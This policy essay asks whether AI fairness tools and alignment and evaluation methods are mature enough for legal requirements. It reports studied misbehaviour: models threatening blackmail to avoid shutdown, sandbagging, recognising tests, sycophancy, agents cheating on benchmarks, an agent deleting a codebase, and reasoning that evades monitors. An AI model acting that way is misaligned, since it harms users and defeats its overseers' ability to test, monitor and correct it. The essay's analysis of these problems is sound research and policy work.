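European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, commissioned a 2021 report by Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses on the EU's plans for AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone*, they found that policymakers wrongly assumed that removing bias from a dataset would make any system built on it fair. They also objected that such corrections turn political questions into design choices that companies make. They wanted governments to be able to prohibit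 or stop harmful systems, and European Digital Rights called for bans on uses that inherently violate fundamental rights.

For these critics, a lack of reliable fairness tools is a reason for stricter rules. A government can ban facial recognition in public places without deciding which error rates should be equal, but it needs strong evidence that the harm justifies losing the benefits.

Illinois has chosen an approach between requiring audits and banning whole uses of AI. Since January 2026 it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). This makes employers responsible for the result, whatever checks they carried out. But when an applicant complains about unequal effects, someone still has to measure them, so the question of which measure to use comes up again in court.

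### Five tests of maturity

A published method is not necessarily ready for the law to require. Five tests cover what a legislator needs to know to decide whether it is.

Five questions bear on whether algorithmic fairness tools are settled practice. The first is whether people agree on a definition of fairness, since a company can't aim for it if the law allows several incompatible versions. The second is whether the measurement predicts what happens in real use. The third is whether a remedy works in practice, and not only on the data its developers used. The fourth is whether outsiders can repeat the check, so that nobody has to take the company's word for it. The fifth is whether a regulator can recognise compliance, because otherwise it can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

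A drink-driving limit passes all five. The law specifies a blood alcohol level, which is closely related to the risk of a crash. A driver can comply by not drinking, a second laboratory can test the same sample, and a police officer can tell whether someone is over the limit.

Fairness tools do less well, and their results depend on the product. The table compares software that identifies a person's sex from a photograph with software that selects job applicants.

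| Test | Photograph software | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target defined in an agreed way? | Mostly: similar accuracy for each group | Partly: the impact ratio is a convention, but people dispute whether it measures fairness |
| Does the measurement predict real use? | Partly: a set of test photographs may not resemble those in use | Partly: an employer's own records can, but pooled or random data can't |
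| Does a remedy work in practice? | Yes in repeated tests, though less certainly elsewhere | Unproven: New York's audits don't show whether discrimination fell |
| Can outsiders repeat the check? | Yes, if they can submit photographs | Rarely, because employers hold the applicants' data |
| Can a regulator recognise compliance? | Probably, if the law sets an error limit and a test | Partly: officials can check the paperwork, but not easily the fairness of the tool |

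Photograph software does better because each picture has a recorded answer to compare with the software's, while nobody has a record of which rejected applicants would have been good employees. The definition of the target is also not fully settled, since some people object to any software that assigns a sex to strangers, however accurate.

Fairness tools as a whole merit a "partly" on the first, second, third and fifth tests, and a "sometimes" on the fourth. The harm is well documented and often measurable, but the remedies are much less dependable. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late, which supports the low score for recognising compliance.

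These scores already justify some requirements, such as having employers calculate selection rates from their own records, report how much data is missing and give an inspector access to the underlying figures. Employers could do all of this without agreement on a perfect measure of fairness. A duty to certify that a hiring tool is free of bias would be much harder to justify, because no auditor can yet establish that for every group, employer and use.

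## How mature alignment and evaluation methods are

Anyone who wants binding rules for the most capable AI models has to say whether there is a method that works and that the law could require, the same question that caused New York so much trouble. The candidates are evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave, and alignment methods, which are meant to make a system behave as its developers or users intend. The five tests of maturity that apply to fairness tools also apply to these methods.

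### What testers and developers are aiming for

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), separates things a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities a tester has to infer, such as intelligence. Many tests of dangerous capabilities measure something directly. For example, two people watching a test would agree on whether a model broke into a given computer system.

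Researchers define "aligned" in many ways, some of them incompatible, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators intended. But scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so in practice most research deals only with behaviour. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test could therefore be judged aligned even if its goals weren't what its creators intended.

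Whether a model is aligned also depends on whose intentions count. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them, which both pleases and harms them. Several companies now publish a specification or "constitution" that describes how their models should behave. Testers can check models against these documents, but each company writes its own. A law that required models to be "aligned" would therefore let each developer set the standard.

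Legislators could name particular failures instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten, including deception, inventing facts and helping with harmful requests, and defines each by a specific behaviour. Sycophancy, for example, means abandoning the truth to agree with what a user believes. These targets are about as clear as an impact ratio, but a model could avoid all ten failures and still do serious harm that the list doesn't cover.

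### Whether test results carry over to real use

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, to show how easily people read too much into a benchmark score. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer such questions in other specialised fields, and very weak evidence of general reasoning, although some developers have cited it for that. Safety testing has the same problem, because a model that declines 500 harmful requests might still comply with different requests or with the same ones reworded.

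Tests of AI models have missed failures, including some that real use later exposed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o was so sycophantic that it encouraged some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, and OpenAI's own tests had not caught the problem.

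Test results are less reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment. In other experiments, models have scored lower than they could have, which researchers call "sandbagging".

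A model's ability to recognise tests affects tests of capability less than tests of behaviour. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or it may have held back. Even a perfect result on a behaviour test is open to doubt, because the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

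A perfect test result also leaves statistical uncertainty. If a model passed all 1,000 tests for blackmail, and those tests were a random sample of real situations, a tester could be 95% confident only that the true rate of blackmail was below about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Across a million such situations, it would allow up to 3,000 cases of blackmail. Demonstrating aviation's standard of one failure in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Invented scenarios, however, are not a random sample of real use.

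Bengio and colleagues accept that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst thing testers find shows only that a model can be at least that bad.

### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try, which doesn't separate the best it can do from how dependably it does it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both with simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 right answers.

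| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Nearly every model could get at least one of the 16 right in nearly every set, so the models differ almost entirely in consistency. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

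Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary tasks. On the original question from each set, individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images.

The results are most useful to regulators as a warning about how to test. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake within a set, it usually got only one of the four questions wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who asked only one of the four would usually have missed the problem.

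The measure a regulator needs depends on the danger. Testers assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon need to know the most it can do, because a criminal can keep trying until it works. When they assess whether a safeguard would stop that criminal, they need to know how it performs at its worst. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Participants in a 2025 competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, although developers have made such attacks considerably harder.

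### Training a model not to blackmail

The best evidence on remedies comes from Anthropic, which found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system had access to company emails showing that it was about to be shut down and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training this out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model took the unethical option in three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

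| Added training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of those examples | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right behaviour had little effect by itself. Examples that also explained the reasons for the behaviour had much more. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. This is encouraging because those conversations were so unlike the tests, in which the AI faced the dilemma itself.

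The comparison also shows that a good score can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with revised methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training on scenarios that resemble the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

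A law that required every model to pass a published blackmail test would give companies a reason to train their models to pass that particular test. Regulators would need tests that developers had not seen, and would have to replace them as they leaked. But outsiders can't repeat a test they aren't allowed to read. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about a fifth of their questions and keeping the rest private.

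Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that training does not usually carry over this well. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found one reason why results are hard to predict. They gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because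 they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An inspector who checked only the last stage of training would have found no difference between them.

### Ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find remedies on their own. For each of the ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and kept improving their scores on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one chip. A method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

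A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If it raised a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, it scored 50%. The researchers combined the benchmarks by multiplying these shares and taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. This stopped agents from doing well by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

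For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over, and a regulator that relied on one test could expect the same problem.

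Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures the researchers addressed. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

There may therefore soon be many inexpensive remedies for known failures. But the approach needs good benchmarks, so it helps less with failures that nobody has learned to measure. Most of the models were also far smaller than those that worry governments. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by building training data to imitate the benchmark. Companies under pressure to pass a legal test would face similar temptations.

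### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, inspectors could try to examine how a model reaches its decisions, which is the subject of a field called interpretability. The field's most ambitious aim was to explain a neural network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact.

Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team had done so by December 2025 and now concentrates on solving practical problems directly, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support some of Anthropic's monitoring of models in use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to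 be a main safeguard.

The need for such tools is growing because an easier method, monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A law that required companies to monitor written reasoning could therefore lose much of its value within a few generations of models.

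### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anyone can question a released chatbot, so outsiders can repeat many tests of its behaviour, at least roughly. The results depend on the model's version, tools and instructions, and on how hard the testers try. The Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluators report all of these and what they counted as success.

Outsiders can't repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and they usually can't test models that a company uses only internally without its permission. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.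 Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements let outsiders see far more than they could by using a public chatbot. They are still closer to an inspection than to an experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. The bank comparison is also generous, since a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish. Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the missing passages didn't matter.

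Better technology could reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. In one design that Bengio and colleagues discuss, evaluators would run tests without seeing the model's weights, and the developer wouldn't know exactly which tests they ran. This would protect the developer's secrets and keep it from training on the tests. Researchers know such systems are possible, but someone still has to build them and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

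### What a regulator could verify today

A regulator with access to a company's records could check whether the company had published a safety framework, run the tests it promised and reported incidents on time. The regulator could also rerun a specified capability test and check whether the score matched the company's, or hire experts to attack a model's safeguards and record how long they took to get through.

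A regulator couldn't verify that a model was aligned, because there is no agreed definition of alignment and no test that rules out hidden failures. Bengio and colleagues point out in the safety report that there is also no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. A numerical limit like aviation's wouldn't help yet, because computer scientists can't reliably estimate how likely an AI system is to avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

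Even companies' own promises are hard to check. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) lists this among its main findings, along with the vulnerability of safeguards to sophisticated attacks. Checking may become even harder because developers now use AI systems to run safety tests and supervise other AI systems. Nobody has verified that the supervising systems are aligned, so a company could follow its procedures exactly without its staff knowing whether they worked.

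### Bias tests for language models

Both fairness and alignment researchers study bias in language models. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants, fairness researchers would want to know its selection rates. Chen and colleagues list "social bias" as one of ten alignment failures and define it as letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes.

A tester can ask a chatbot to assess the same CV 1,000 times under a man's name and 1,000 under a woman's. The applicants are equally qualified because only the name differs. No employer has to hand over records, and another tester can repeat the experiment. The test therefore avoids missing data on applicants and employers' control of the evidence, two of the worst problems with New York's audits.

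The definition isn't right for every task, however, since a doctor's advice should sometimes depend on a patient's sex. A model might treat two names equally in a test and still favour men's CVs in practice, for example by preferring hobbies or career paths more common among men. The employer may also add its own instructions or overrule the chatbot.

The agents' leading training method reduced social bias in Olmo-3-7B, a small model, on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. This result is promising, but nobody has shown that such training makes hiring less discriminatory. If an employer used the trained model, the city would still need the selection rates for the employer's actual applicants.

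### How the two fields compare

Alignment methods score worse than fairness tools on most of the five tests, but capability tests do at least as well.

| Test | Fairness tools | Capability tests and safeguards against misuse | Alignment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target defined in an agreed way? | Partly: measures exist but conflict | Mostly, for a specific task | No for "aligned"; partly for a named failure |
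| Does the measurement predict real use? | Partly | Partly: success proves an ability, but failure doesn't rule it out | Weakly: models may behave differently when tested |
| Does a remedy work in practice? | Partly | Partly: safeguards slow attackers but don't stop all of them | Partly for named failures; unproven in general |
| Can outsiders repeat the check? | Sometimes | Often for released models, rarely for internal ones | Tests of behaviour sometimes; training almost never |
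| Can a regulator recognise compliance? | Partly | Partly: it can rerun a specified test | Only compliance with procedures |

The two fields differ in degree, and neither has a remedy that legislators could write into law and never revisit. Anyone who wants binding rules on discrimination now, but not yet on loss of control, needs another reason, such as the much stronger evidence that discrimination is already happening.

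The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature. Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, and the main remaining challenges are getting everyone to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. The case for requiring a known method is therefore much stronger here than for alignment in general.

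### From immature methods to no regulation

Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that AI safety science was too young for developers to know how to comply. Researchers have learned a good deal since then, but her premise still holds for alignment. Whether that is a reason not to regulate depends on what the rule requires.

A strong reason not to prescribe a training method by law is that better methods may be found later. If a law in 2025 had required developers to train their models on examples of refusing to blackmail people, it would have locked in an approach that reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Companies might then have spent their effort proving that they had used enough examples, even though the better methods turned out to use entirely different data.

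Disclosure rules don't depend on reliable evaluation methods. A company can honestly report a flawed test, and outsiders can learn from the flaws if the report is detailed enough. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that before anyone uses an AI system in a critical area such as health care, its developer should state what each evaluation is meant to prove and why it is valid evidence. Companies could do this today, and regulators could at least see when a developer's claim went beyond what the test covered.

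Liability doesn't require an approved method either. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer was careful, so a court doesn't have to decide which alignment technique a reasonable company would have used. This gives the developer a reason to look for better techniques. But victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and no company could pay for the worst catastrophes.

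Governments can also limit what AI systems may do. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Restricting the agent's access would have contained the damage, even if nobody understood why the agent deleted the code. Similarly, a government could keep autonomous agents away from the controls of a power station until there is better evidence about how they behave. It would need good evidence that the danger justified losing the agents' benefits, but it could act before anyone knew how to fix misalignment.

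Immature science can even be a reason for stricter rules. If nobody knows how to test whether a model is safe, the company releasing it doesn't know either. Someone who says the methods are too weak to support a legal duty can't also use them to prove that no duty is necessary. This is the reasoning behind barring a model's release until the developer has shown that it is safe.

### When a standard amounts to a ban

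Opponents reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. They are right if the standard requires proof that a model will never cause a catastrophe, because no developer can provide that proof.

Regulators could set a standard for release without requiring proof that a model is safe. They could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For many models, the simplest argument is that they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, and most chatbots could probably meet the standard this way. Capability tests can support that argument reasonably well if independent experts try hard to make the model succeed at the tasks with its safeguards switched off.

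Developers of the strongest models couldn't rely for long on the argument that their models aren't capable of serious harm. Several developers already can't rule out that their models would help with biological or cyber attacks. Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to show that safeguards will hold or that the model won't misbehave, and the evidence for either claim is much weaker. A standard that most models could meet would therefore become hardest to meet for the models that most need checking. Supporters would say this is the standard's purpose, while opponents would say it stops progress just as AI becomes most useful.

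Staged release could make the choice between regulating and continuing research less stark. Drug companies test a medicine on a few people before they try it on thousands, and the Singapore Consensus suggests that field tests of AI could expand in the same way. A developer might first give a model to a few hundred vetted users, then to more if monitoring found no serious problems. This would produce evidence that no laboratory test can, but it works best for harms that appear early and at a small scale. It would do little to detect a model that behaved well until it had wider access, and it would come too late for one that escaped during internal use.

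If a legislature still wants a standard that no current model of a certain kind can meet, it should defend the rule as a ban. It would then need to show that the danger is serious enough to justify losing the models' benefits, and say what research result would lift the restriction. Otherwise companies would not know what to work towards, and the regulator would come under pressure to approve models on evidence it knew was weak.
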